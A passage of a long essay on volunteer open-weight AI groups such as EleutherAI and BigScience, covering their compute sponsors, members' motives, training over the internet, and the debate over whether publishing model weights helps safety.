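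The terms were easy to accept, since EleutherAI already meant to distil and publish the model. Biderman wrote that CoreWeave liked open-source code and wanted to break the monopoly of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Even so, the deal made it harder to hold the model back, because publication was no longer only the group's own plan, which it could drop, but also a promise to the company supplying the machines. There is no sign that CoreWeave would have insisted on releasing a model that looked dangerous, but the terms Biderman announced included no safety test and no provision for withholding the model if it failed one.

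CoreWeave had more control over the model's size and timing. By the summer of 2021, EleutherAI had software that could train a model of 175 billion weights, but the chip shortage had left it without the hardware to run it. When CoreWeave's cluster was ready, the group trained a model of 20 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that took about 4.8 × 10²² operations, or 15 per cent of what GPT-3 needed for its 300 billion tokens. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-3 at $4.6 million. At the same price per operation, CoreWeave's gift was worth around $700,000, though that is a rough guess because prices and processors had changed by then.

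The company does not seem to have strictly limited the volunteers' use of its processors. According to EleutherAI, they reached the end of the Pile after about 300 billion tokens but continued for another 100 billion because the model was still improving. Extending training would have been harder for BigScience, which had a fixed period on a public machine.

CoreWeave also got to offer the model to customers a week before the weights came out, which Biderman's message had not mentioned. When EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B on 2 February 2022, it sent readers to GooseAI, a new service from CoreWeave and Anlatan, a company that already used EleutherAI's models in its own product. Customers could not get the model anywhere else until 9 February, so CoreWeave had a small commercial interest in delay as well as a promise of publication.

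### Google, the French state and Stability AI

Google's terms look looser, since EleutherAI mentions no condition about publishing what it trained on TPUs, the processors Google designs for machine learning. Connor Leahy already had free use of them from an earlier project on GPT-2. The TPUs required an awkward software library that the programmers came to hate. They regarded their first two models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, as practice, and left the files on their drives for months, for reasons unrelated to safety, before releasing them in March 2021.

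The TPUs also gave EleutherAI a second supplier, and a project can survive one sponsor refusing its machines if another will lend some. While the group waited for CoreWeave, it used spare TPUs to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and released it in June 2021.

BigScience depended on one supplier, the French state, which gave it enough computing time to train a model the size of GPT-3. The state's conditions, including a deadline and a possible veto, were much stricter than CoreWeave's. A public sponsor has to justify the computing hours to other researchers who wanted them, and probably to a minister if something goes wrong. A private company can lend its machines to whomever it likes and has less reason to ask what the finished model will be able to do.

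Stability AI, the company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, helped EleutherAI through its slump of 2022. EleutherAI credits it with "critical support" in restarting research but does not say how much money it provided. Stability also hired most of the people on EleutherAI's server who had experience with image generators. It supported the open release of their work, but the research gradually moved elsewhere, which suggests that a sponsor can weaken a volunteer group by hiring its members, even while supporting it.

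### How EleutherAI became a non-profit

EleutherAI's leaders came to see unpaid work as the main obstacle. Leahy, who left in 2022 to start Conjecture, a company that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, had found that volunteers would not do boring work. Biderman thought it was extremely hard to teach people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then keep them working for free. EleutherAI added in its March 2023 announcement that most contributors could not keep up advanced research on top of a forty-hour work week.

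Biderman told The NonProfit Times that a formal organisation could keep full-time employees and plan longer projects. Donations and grants funded the new institute. Its first funders included Stability AI, Hugging Face and CoreWeave, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, so it still depended on AI companies.

In February 2025 The Chronicle of Philanthropy put the group's annual budget at under $3 million. By then it also had money from two foundations, Omidyar Network and Open Philanthropy, which has funded research on the risks of AI since 2015. A budget of that size, split equally among the 15 staff of late 2026, would come to less than $200,000 each and leave nothing for processors. Actual pay differs because some staff work part-time, but employees who left for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have seen their pay triple or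 quadruple.

Biderman turned down a prominent venture capitalist's offer to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its 501(c)(3) status. This is the US tax category for charities, which may not pay profits to owners. Foundations nonetheless ask her how they can know that EleutherAI won't "pull an OpenAI", meaning start as a charity and become a business. The refusal matters for releases because investors would have expected a return, and it is hard to charge for weights that anyone can download. A foundation that worries about AI risk can also put pressure on a group by declining to renew a grant, but it owns no shares and can't replace the management. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman urged US senators to support more funding for open AI research, which might give groups like hers an alternative to investors and foundations.

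The Chronicle also goes too far in writing that EleutherAI now does targeted research and maintains software "instead of building new models". Biderman explained that the group no longer tries to build the largest open models, because others with far larger budgets are doing so. Four months later, in June 2025, EleutherAI announced the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text. Its researchers and their partners used that text to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights. The longer training run covered 2 trillion tokens, which works out to about 8.4 × 10²² operations, nearly twice as many as GPT-NeoX-20B took. The partners included universities and companies, so EleutherAI may not have paid for the processors itself.

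EleutherAI no longer competes on model size, but it still trains models. In late 2026 it lists models for mathematical reasoning and protein structure prediction among its current work. A small budget and borrowed machines are still enough to train a model with more computing power than was used for the one that made the group well known.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face has funded EleutherAI, hosted BigScience and helped run BigCode. It may soon belong to Nvidia, which makes most of the processors these groups borrow. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the agreement on 3 September 2026. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) gave the price as $12.93 billion and promised that the site would stay open to every developer's models and that users would not need Nvidia's processors.

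EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nvidia still expected to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. American officials may object to the deal. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, describes questions from the Justice Department about whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals.

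Volunteer groups could replace Hugging Face's site more easily than its other support. The makers of GPT-NeoX-20B could put its weights on another server in an afternoon, though they would lose some visibility, since more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share models, data and applications. Hugging Face also lent BigCode a cluster and paid the people who kept BigScience running. Huang's promises are about the site, so a new owner could end that kind of help without breaking them. It could also expand that help, since Nvidia has far more processors to lend.

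The purchase would also give Nvidia the power to take down a dangerous model's page on Hugging Face, which would stop most people from finding new copies. Few other organisations have any such power over weights after publication. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run the models, so it would have a financial reason to use this power sparingly.

### Training on volunteers' own machines

Volunteers who pooled their own computers would not need a sponsor's cluster. Gensyn, a company that promotes this idea for AI, traces it to SETI@home, which used more than 5 million volunteers' computers to look for signs of extraterrestrial life. That work could be split into pieces that each computer finished alone, but training a model can't be split this way because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

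In a data centre, the processors exchange results constantly. Each one takes a different batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. They average their results, all apply the same change, and begin the next step. The cables between them are fast enough that the exchange takes a fraction of a second.

Home internet connections are far too slow for volunteers' computers to send a full update after every training step. For a model with 7 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, an update is 14 gigabytes, or 112 billion bits, and takes about 19 minutes to send at 100 megabits a second. If the calculations for one step take ten seconds, a computer that sent a full update each time would spend more than 99 per cent of its time waiting.

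The main remedy is to exchange updates less often:

1. Every computer downloads the same starting weights.
2. Each trains alone on its own share of the text, for perhaps 500 steps.
3. It subtracts the starting weights from its new ones and sends the difference.
4. A coordinating program averages the differences, applies the result to the shared weights and sends them out for the next round.

With ten-second steps, each computer now works for 5,000 seconds and sends for 1,120, so it spends about 82 per cent of its time working, not counting the wait for the new weights. But the copies drift apart while the computers work alone. If they drift too far, the average of their changes may be worse than any one copy's changes.

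Compression can shorten the remaining transfer time. A computer can round each number in its update from 16 bits to 4, which cuts the 19 minutes to under five, or it can send only the largest changes and save the others for later. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes Psyche, a system for training on underused hardware, and says it reduces data transfer by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold reduction would cut 19 minutes to about one second.

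Memory is a harder limit. During training, a processor has to hold the weights, the changes it is calculating and running averages of earlier changes, which commonly take up about 16 bytes per weight in total. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, while a good home graphics card has 24 or 32. BigScience's *Petals* gets around this by splitting the model between homes, so that each computer holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. It produces up to six tokens a second from a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, which is fast enough for a chatbot. But Petals is a tool for running and fine-tuning finished models, and pre-training would send far more data between homes.

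### CrowdGPT and larger runs

CrowdGPT, a project that appeared in 2026, aims to train a shared model from scratch on volunteers' own computers. *Crowd-v1* describes the project's first model, which has 657,787,392 weights. (It also gives a figure of 502 million, but the listed layer dimensions add up exactly to the higher number.) At that size the problems above nearly disappear. Training needs about 10.5 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have, and a full update takes 105 seconds to send at 100 megabits a second.

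By early December 2026, CrowdGPT had no results to judge. It has published weights that are random numbers for volunteers to start from, and it warns that the model cannot produce coherent text until they have trained it. People had downloaded the model 712 times in a month, though not all of them necessarily took part in the training.

Even a successful CrowdGPT run would prove little about training large models. A common guideline is to train on at least 20 tokens per weight, or about 13 billion tokens for this model. That takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single home graphics card running at 20 trillion operations a second could finish in a month. Training GPT-NeoX-20B took over 900 times as many operations. CrowdGPT would show something new if its volunteers trained a model that none of them could have trained alone.

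Larger runs over the internet have relied on professional hardware. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, people could at first contribute to INTELLECT-1, an earlier model from the company Prime Intellect, only by paying about $20 an hour to rent data-centre processors that the company had selected.

In May 2025 Nous Research began using Psyche to train Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, and planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens. The full run would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a hundred times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B took. At 16 bytes per weight, each complete copy of Consilience in training needs 640 gigabytes of memory, so a participant needs a server full of data-centre processors. Several of the company's best-known models are still fine-tuned versions of other developers' weights, which suggests that training over the internet has not yet given it a competitive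 model of its own.

### Who could stop such a model

CoreWeave could have ended the training of GPT-NeoX-20B by switching off one cluster. Prime Intellect could have done much the same by ending the rentals. Nous Research designed its Psyche network, which it calls "censorship-resistant", to make such a shutdown difficult. If one supplier withdrew its processors, the others could carry on. Participants coordinate through Solana, a blockchain, which is a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator controls it.

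The developers keep more power than that phrase implies. Somebody has to write the software, choose the text and decide what model to train. If Nous left, participants who have never met would struggle to agree on who should replace it. CrowdGPT is even easier to disrupt. Its code is in one developer's GitHub account and its starting weights are on Hugging Face, so either site could make it hard for newcomers to join. Existing participants could share the files themselves, because the developer published checksums, short codes that show whether anyone has altered a copy.

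In the simplest design, a group that trains on strangers' machines cannot withhold the finished model, because each participant needs a complete and recent copy of the weights to train them. Anyone can save that copy, including someone who joined only to get it. EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B a week before publishing it, and could in principle have changed its mind in that time. A group that shares the weights throughout training would have to test for dangerous abilities during the run, and if it stopped the run, everyone would still have the last version. Splitting the model among participants, as Petals does, would avoid this if no participant could collect all the parts, but the group would then again need someone to decide who may assemble them.

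This is still a long way off for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at 2 bytes each, and one uncompressed update would take more than five days on the same home connection. Anyone training a model that size across the internet in 2026 would be using data centres, and a government could find the owners and ask them to stop.

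## Why people join and why groups publish

Volunteers, groups and sponsors can have different reasons for working on the same model. Laurence Golding, a web developer, was bored, found EleutherAI through a Reddit post, and spent the next month scraping and processing data. EleutherAI wrote that safety research had always been a primary motivation for its work. CoreWeave, which supplied the processors, had asked to be thanked prominently and for the weights to be published.

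Members, groups and sponsors have different motives, so they would lose different things if a group withheld a model that looked dangerous. A member who joined to learn would keep the knowledge. A group that exists to publish models would give up much of its purpose, and a sponsor that expected public weights might not lend its machines again.

### What EleutherAI's members said

In July 2021 EleutherAI marked its first anniversary with a history in which ten members described what the group had meant to them. According to the unsigned part, the original project was "a small little tinker project for a few bored nerds". The founders had free processors and did not expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had nothing better to do.

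The signed accounts are similar. Jason Phang, then a doctoral student, wrote that the server had replaced office water-cooler conversations for people suddenly cut off from one another. Stella Biderman was in a "depressive funk" when a friend introduced her to the group, and she credited its members' passion and ambition with bringing her out of it. Janko Prester, who designs user interfaces, came for the discussion and ended up on several projects because machine-learning engineers hate writing JavaScript and need someone to do it for them.

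Shivanshu Purohit was annoyed at not having access to GPT-3, which OpenAI then offered only to approved users, and wanted to see how a group on Discord could dare to copy it. Purohit later found a first stable job, largely through friends made in the group.

None of the ten said they had joined so that anyone could download the weights, though Purohit's complaint about access comes close. Yet the unsigned part describes alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, as central to why the group builds large models. Both accounts may be true, since the founders could have cared about alignment from the start while newcomers came for the fun and began to care about it later. Purohit started thinking about AI safety only after joining.

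The history was written by people who had stayed, so it leaves out anyone who quickly lost interest. It is also a cheerful anniversary post full of jokes, and some of the ten may have played down their more serious reasons. But the group's behaviour fits what they wrote. The programmers had delayed releasing their first two models partly because they did not expect people to care about small ones. If public access had been their main aim, they would probably have uploaded the files sooner.

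### Who took part in BigScience

Akiki and colleagues mapped 308 of BigScience's contributors across 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. In the closing survey, most of the 24 respondents said they had joined to learn something or because they believed in the project's goals. That is too few answers to tell which reason was more common across the project.

BigScience's organisers say people took part because they believed in the vision, expected to gain something, or both. The possible gains included visibility, jobs, co-authorship, training and contacts. The project led to at least 16 papers besides those on its model and dataset, which matters to researchers whose careers depend on publications.

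The organisers also encouraged members to pursue their own interests. Some working groups, such as those on biomedical data and historical texts, became separate projects. At events held to find training text, participants could list sources that were useful in their own work even if BigScience had no use for them. Someone could therefore gain a lot from BigScience without caring much whether it released BLOOM.

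Because BigScience had no legal status, employees of technology companies could take part as individuals without asking their managers for formal approval, which would have been harder with an official consortium. But it also made joining more complicated for companies whose lawyers had a strong say over staff activities.

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that fine-tuned existing models to act as chat assistants, ran a larger survey, which 270 contributors answered. Contributors wrote and rated example conversations. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that 41 per cent of respondents had never worked on a community project before. About 62 per cent found the tasks enjoyable and engaging, while almost 96 per cent were glad they had contributed. At least a third were therefore glad to have contributed even though they did not describe the tasks as enjoyable and engaging, so enjoyment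 does not fully explain why people valued taking part. The organisers recruited respondents through Discord and acknowledge that active contributors were more likely to answer.

### Interviews at fourteen projects

The study by Linåker and colleagues, first posted in September 2025, is one of the first to compare motives across projects. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. To choose the projects, they started with text-generating models on Hugging Face that others had adapted more than 100 times, kept the 250 most downloaded in the previous 30 days, and then used downloads and online discussions to look for the most active ones.

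This procedure found no community-driven projects, which suggests that volunteers had little to do with the most popular models. The researchers then added projects they already knew about. Five of the final fourteen came from the original list and nine from these additions. One researcher coded each interview by theme and another checked the coding. They also asked the interviewees to verify the results.

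They found five ways of organising a project:

| Organisational model | Who has authority | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One company | The company | Meta's Llama; Hugging Face's SmolLM |
| One research institute | The institute, with some influence from partners and donors | Ai2's Olmo; AI Singapore's SEA-LION |
| Several institutions | The partners, under a joint agreement | OpenGPT-X, a group of ten German organisations |
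| Grassroots project with a non-profit sponsor | A core group employed by the non-profit or close to it | EleutherAI's Pythia; SpeakLeash's Bielik; Aya |
| Grassroots project with a company sponsor | Working groups, though the company may have the final say | BigScience |

Aya is hard to classify. Linåker and colleagues count Cohere's research arm as a non-profit in one part of their study, but later group Aya with BigScience as a company-sponsored project.

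They divide the motives they heard about into social, economic and technological ones. The social motives range from widening access to AI to personal passion, the economic ones include careers and new markets, and the technological ones include reproducible research. These headings do not separate a volunteer's reasons from a company's. The main motives look different when sorted by who has them:

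| Whose reasons | Motives in the interviews |
|---|---|
| A member's, for giving time | Learning and mentoring; passion for open source; recognition from peers; a better career |
| A group's, for publishing | Wider access to AI; neglected languages; research that others can reproduce; shared tools; a duty to the taxpayers who funded the work |
| A company's or other sponsor's | New markets; lower costs; a reputation for expertise; recruits; partners to help it compete with the largest firms |

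Some motives belong in more than one row. A BigScience interviewee said that communities and laboratories release models "to get recognition and to shape the narrative" about who is doing the best work. Linåker and colleagues cite this remark as evidence of both social and economic motives.

The study contains less evidence about volunteers than its size suggests. Only five of the projects relied heavily on them (EleutherAI, BigScience, Aya, SpeakLeash and Masakhane), and Linåker and colleagues interviewed one person from each. They acknowledge that they spoke to developers and did not separately interview contributors or users. Much of their evidence about why volunteers join therefore reflects what the people running the projects believe. One interviewee from the Chinese company Ant Group guessed that half of China's open-source AI community were doctoral students who did nothing but sleep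 and work.

The interviewees may also have misremembered events or wanted their projects to look good, and the study does not measure how common each motive is. It is more reliable on the reasons groups give for publishing, which the interviewees were well placed to know.

A recurring motive was replication, which means independently rebuilding a model that its maker has not fully published. EleutherAI, BigScience and OpenGPT-X all began by trying to recreate OpenAI's GPT models. Teams at Hugging Face and Ant Group later tried to match DeepSeek-R1, whose weights were public but whose training data and software were not. A secret model gives outsiders a clear goal they know is achievable, so a company that withholds a model because it is dangerous may encourage someone else to build a public one.

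### What sponsors gain from publication

Public computing centres wanted help testing their machines. According to Linåker and colleagues, an administrator of the Jean Zay supercomputer invited Hugging Face to stress-test it, and BigScience grew out of that invitation. Cyfronet approached SpeakLeash while building a new machine called Helios. Cyfronet needed to run benchmarks anyway, so it offered to lend some of the computing power for a language model. A stress test is just as useful if nobody publishes the model, though a public agency may want to show taxpayers a result.

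Intel and AMD helped adapt EleutherAI's training software because they wanted it to run well on their chips. Both companies benefit when other people use the software, whether or not EleutherAI releases another model. Google also gave processors to the National Library of Norway. The library's interviewee said the only requirement was that the research be open and that the library publish on it, so a paper might be enough.

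Hugging Face had more to gain from the release itself, since its business depends on people sharing models. A computing centre could probably accept a decision to withhold a model more easily than a company whose customers want to use it. Hugging Face also used what it learned from BigScience to improve its website and software. Some participants took code and techniques from the project to the AI companies Mistral and Cohere.

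### Comparison with open-source software

People have written free software together for decades, and researchers have asked them why since the early 2000s. For *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021), Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues surveyed 242 contributors in the summer of 2020. They first asked people to explain their motives in their own words, then asked whether they agreed with each of 21 possible reasons.

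When respondents saw the list, 93 per cent agreed that they contributed to improve their skills, 91 per cent that they enjoyed writing programs, and 67 per cent that they wanted better career opportunities. About 80 per cent agreed that source code should be open. But when they explained in their own words why they started, only 13 per cent mentioned ideology and 4 per cent their career. People readily accept both noble and selfish motives when a survey suggests them, so interviews and surveys of model builders probably overstate the importance of each motive they list.

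The reasons for staying also differed from the reasons for starting:

| Reason, in contributors' own words | For starting | For continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Needing the software themselves | 29% | 22% |
| Learning | 21% | 23% |
| Altruism | 18% | 27% |
| Ideology | 13% | 9% |
| Fun | 9% | 19% |
| Reputation | 4% | 11% |
| Career | 4% | 7% |

Hostility to big companies was a minor motive. Limiting the power of large software firms ranked 16th of the 21 reasons, and defeating proprietary software ranked 18th. Biderman had welcomed CoreWeave's wish to break Microsoft's monopoly, but most of the members' accounts from that year are about friends, learning and excitement.

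Personal need probably matters less to volunteers who build language models than to programmers. A programmer who needs a new feature can write it over a weekend and use it on Monday, while someone who cleans training text gets nothing usable until the whole group has finished and a sponsor has supplied the machines. Careers may matter more to model builders because many are young. OpenAssistant's contributors had a median age of 26, and Gerosa and colleagues found that the odds of mentioning career as a reason to continue were ten times as high among people with up to three years' experience as among those with at least fifteen.

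### Models for neglected languages

Personal need matters more when commercial models work badly in a volunteer's language. Masakhane's interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that other people had collected many African datasets but African researchers had to pay to use them. Their universities did not see this as a priority, so little research got done. Masakhane's members decided to make their own dataset, and they needed public access for practical reasons as well as on principle.

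Masakhane also teaches its volunteers to program, train models, design experiments and write papers. Several have gone on to graduate study abroad. A student can therefore join to work on a language or to build a career, and end up doing both.

Aya's organisers found it easier to recruit speakers of languages with little digital text, because those speakers had seen their languages left out of models. The organisers asked for questions about local history, literature and recipes, which a translation from English would miss. Even a good engineer cannot supply this knowledge without speaking the language. After the release, members built Maya, a version that handles more than text, and the core staff were not actively involved.

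SpeakLeash publishes compressed versions of its Polish models so that people can run them on weak computers, which shows an interest in everyday use as well as research. A company could meet some of the everyday demand with a closed chatbot that spoke excellent Polish, but researchers would have no weights to study, and volunteers would have less chance to learn how to train a model.

People who care about a language sometimes still want something in return for their work. Masakhane's interviewee warned against "extractive relationships" and recommended asking contributors how they wanted to be credited or paid. Masakhane decided to hire a community manager because volunteers kept leaving when their lives or jobs changed.

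A group like this can succeed without the most capable model in the world. If its model turned out to have a dangerous ability unrelated to language, the group could try to remove that ability and still give members most of what they joined for. A group that set out to match GPT-3 had less room to remove abilities, because it was trying to reproduce everything GPT-3 could do.

### Ideals, credit and jobs

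Publishing openly lets people both act on their principles and advertise their skills. Cases where it serves mainly one of these motives can help show which matters more.

The National Library of Norway published all the code for its speech-recognition model, although its interviewee thought that perhaps two to four people had built on it. The library gained almost no attention from this and did it on principle, because the public pays for its work. This is only indirect evidence about volunteers, since the library's staff are salaried. EleutherAI's effort to check the licences of its training data is closer evidence. The work is slow and unglamorous and leaves the group with less text, but it gives users of the data more legal certainty. EleutherAI's early members also kept working in public after other laboratories had used their ideas without credit.

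Other evidence suggests that people also want recognition. The Norwegian interviewee said that everybody wants to train a model and "nobody wants to do the data work". That is an exaggeration, since EleutherAI's volunteers spent months on the Pile, but a wish to be useful would not by itself make training more popular than preparing data. The interviewee from Ant Group had seen many open AI projects appear for a month or two and then disappear for good. This would make sense if a release brings attention and maintenance brings very little, although people also abandon projects because a better model has come out. EleutherAI's interviewee said its training software was short of outside contributors partly because contributing was a huge amount of work for anyone who was not benefiting from it.

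There is some evidence of what programmers do as well as what they say. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) cites a study by Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck, who found that contributors to open-source software do more visible work when they are about to look for a job. It also cites earlier research showing that employers look at candidates' GitHub profiles. Volunteers who build models have similar reasons to make their work visible, and many of EleutherAI's volunteers left for paid jobs within two years of its founding.

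Ideals seem to explain better than credit or jobs why a volunteer group gives its models away instead of selling access to them. The desire for credit or a job better explains who joins, which tasks they choose and when they leave. Neither motive requires the group to publish every model it trains, but members who want recognition have a reason to prefer publication even when the group's ideals would allow it to wait.

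A group could provide much of that recognition without releasing weights. BigScience's participants became co-authors of papers, and OpenAI's researchers became well known for GPT-3 even though the company did not release the weights. But Horace He, one of the ten people who wrote for EleutherAI's anniversary, pointed out that many of its early members lacked traditional credentials. For people without a well-known university or employer, a model that strangers can download and test is better proof of skill than a paper describing one. They would probably lose the most if their group withheld the model.

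## The argument that publishing weights helps safety

EleutherAI did not mention jobs or credentials when it defended its releases in public. In a 2021 post, while its members were still planning a model on the scale of GPT-3, EleutherAI argued that publishing such a model would make society safer. It gave three reasons:

- Some safety research is possible only with the weights of a large model, and GPT-3 had shown that models of its size do not end the world.
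- OpenAI had already done more than 99 per cent of the damage by publishing the paper that described GPT-3.
- Keeping models secret does not protect people from false and manipulative text, because attackers have other tools.

Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) repeated much of this case in *GPT-NeoX-20B* when they released the model, but warned that the case "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". Phang and colleagues cite the two texts as evidence that the group thinks seriously about its major releases, but the group relied much more on argument than on tests. Black and colleagues tested the model's grasp of language, arithmetic and general knowledge. They had partly designed it to write code, but did not test that ability because they had underestimated how difficult and expensive the tests would be.

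### Research that needs the weights

EleutherAI thought the first AI powerful enough to transform the world might be a much larger version of GPT-3, with no new scientific idea in its design. If so, researchers could study the danger early, using existing models. Some of that work requires the weights. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out from a model's internal numbers how it arrives at an answer, which they can't do by sending text to a company's server. They may also need a large model, since some abilities, such as picking up a task from a few examples, become noticeable only at a certain size.

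In 2022, Black and colleagues listed seven works that earlier public releases had made possible, including studies of how much text language models memorise and how they work internally. One of the seven looked for misogyny and pornography in collections of images and captions, so it depended on open data rather than open weights.

Companies could give trusted researchers private access instead of publishing weights. Black and colleagues objected that this leaves a company in control of what its critics can examine. GPT-3 cost money to use, and OpenAI kept its training data secret. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. These are good reasons to want a model outside its maker's control, but better private access would weaken the case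 for giving the weights to everybody.

GPT-3's record was also weaker evidence than EleutherAI suggested. OpenAI controlled access to the model, so its record showed little about what strangers would do with weights they could alter. MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, told the US government in its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) that no reliable method exists for ruling out unexpected abilities in a trained model. A good record for any model therefore covers only what people have tried so far.

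EleutherAI's best reply is that its models were weaker than one thousands of people had already used. GPT-NeoX-20B scored below the largest GPT-3 model on nearly all the language tests that Black and colleagues ran on both. Even MIRI thought the systems of 2024 were probably too limited to cause a catastrophe. EleutherAI was very likely right about the risk from its own model, even if its argument had weaknesses.

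EleutherAI also said that it would not publish a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters" (weights), because no one could know what such a system might do. A quadrillion weights is about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3 has and 357 times as many as Kimi K3. Training such a model on 20 tokens per weight would take about 1.2 × 10³² operations, or 2.5 billion times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B took, so the promise did not restrict any model the group could have trained.

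The number is less useful than the reason for it, which is that a group should not publish a model when nobody has experience with anything like it. The rule would not restrict a group that trails the leading companies, because somebody else will always have run a comparable model first. It would restrict only a group at the frontier, and no volunteer group has been there.

### What Pythia made possible

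The Pythia models are the best test of the claim about research, because EleutherAI built them for researchers. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The group trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy of it without near-duplicates. All the models trained on the same dataset were given the same text in the same order. The group saved 154 versions of each model during training and published them all, with tools that show exactly which text a model had been trained on by any point. No other model family they compared offered more than 30 saved versions of every member.

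Biderman and colleagues used these records for three studies. In the first, they asked whether a model is more likely to memorise a passage it sees early or late in training. They found memorised passages spread at random throughout the run, so a developer cannot protect private text by moving it to the beginning.

For the second study, the researchers restarted training from versions saved near the end and repeated the last 7 or 21 per cent of the run with most pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced the model's gender bias on a test designed to measure it. An outsider with only the finished weights could have fine-tuned them on altered text, but could not have repeated part of the original training to see what effect the original text had.

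The third study followed up a finding that GPT-J did better on arithmetic problems that appeared more often in the Pile. Biderman and colleagues used Pythia to see when that kind of link develops. After 65,000 training steps, about 45 per cent of the way through, accuracy in models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to depend on how often the relevant terms had appeared in the training data. Smaller models mostly never showed the effect.

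The three studies of memorisation, pronouns and word counts produced real discoveries, and they required more than weights. But none of them measures a catastrophic risk. The closest connection is that a developer who filters training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model has to know how the model's abilities depend on that data. EleutherAI's argument holds only if research on present models carries over to much more powerful ones, and these studies cannot establish that it does.

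Researchers elsewhere have treated Pythia as a research tool, as intended. *Hidden Holes* (2024), a study of the mathematical shape of language models' internal representations, describes it as a suite for analysing models across sizes and stages of training. Pythia also gave criminals very little that they couldn't get elsewhere, since it performed about as well as other public models of the same size. Its research value came from its training records, which are of little help to anyone trying to misuse the model.

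This matters more now that companies publish the weights of much stronger models than any volunteer group can produce. Most of these companies don't release the training data. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need the data to tell whether a model has amplified a bias or merely copied it, and to check whether test questions were in its training data. Volunteer groups can still publish their data, though Ai2 also does this, with salaried staff and larger models.

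Safety researchers may not need the biggest open models. In a 2025 discussion of open weights, one commenter said they had looked for safety research using R1 and V3, two large models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found hardly any. They said people were using smaller models, with 8 or 32 billion weights. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher whose post started the discussion, replied that people also used models with 70 billion weights and would probably move to larger ones. If the commenter was mostly right, a small, well-documented model provides much of the research benefit that EleutherAI wanted, and a group can train one on borrowed machines. Training the largest Pythia model took less than half as many operations as training GPT-NeoX-20B.

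### The damage done by the GPT-3 paper

EleutherAI wrote of GPT-3 that "the only secret was that it was possible." OpenAI had shown that a fairly simple design kept improving as it grew, so anyone with enough money could follow. OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best. EleutherAI listed six large models from other organisations as proof that the technology was spreading, although two of them, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, were older than the GPT-3 paper. EleutherAI offered no calculation for the 99 per cent figure.

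One prediction in the post failed. EleutherAI argued that if "random volunteers on the internet" could build such a model with donated computing, just about anyone could, but the volunteers never built one. They trained a model with 20 billion weights on CoreWeave's machines, and BigScience needed a national supercomputer to match GPT-3's size. Only organisations with millions of dollars could use the paper's recipe, so anyone without that money still needed someone else to publish the weights.

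EleutherAI answered that it expected the top 1 per cent of dangerous actors to cause more than 99 per cent of the damage, and that those actors could afford to train their own models. Black and colleagues likewise wrote a year later that companies and governments were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm. This is plausible for propaganda and surveillance, because a state can hire thousands of people and an individual can't.

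Biology is different, because a pathogen spreads without further spending. One person with modest funds and good instructions might do as much harm as a government. If models ever give reliable instructions, most of the additional risk could come from people who could never have trained a model themselves. The claim about the GPT-3 paper was reasonable for the harms EleutherAI had in mind in 2021, but it gets weaker as models get better at biology.

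### Harm per month and months gained

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues, two of whom worked at EleutherAI, set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Describe how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
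5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When they applied the steps to seven studies of misuse, they found six of the studies incomplete. They acknowledge that their method does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. They set aside AI takeover scenarios, which they call speculative, although takeover was the danger that most worried EleutherAI in its post.

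A simple formula expresses the idea behind EleutherAI's argument:

*added harm = harm per month × months by which the release brings the capability forward*

Greenblatt's post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* gives a figure for the first term. He wrote it soon after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as pathogens. Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of a model that capable would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, or roughly 8,300 a month. This is an average over a small chance of a pandemic and a large chance of no deaths. He was comparing this with a world where nobody publishes such weights and companies guard their closed models well.

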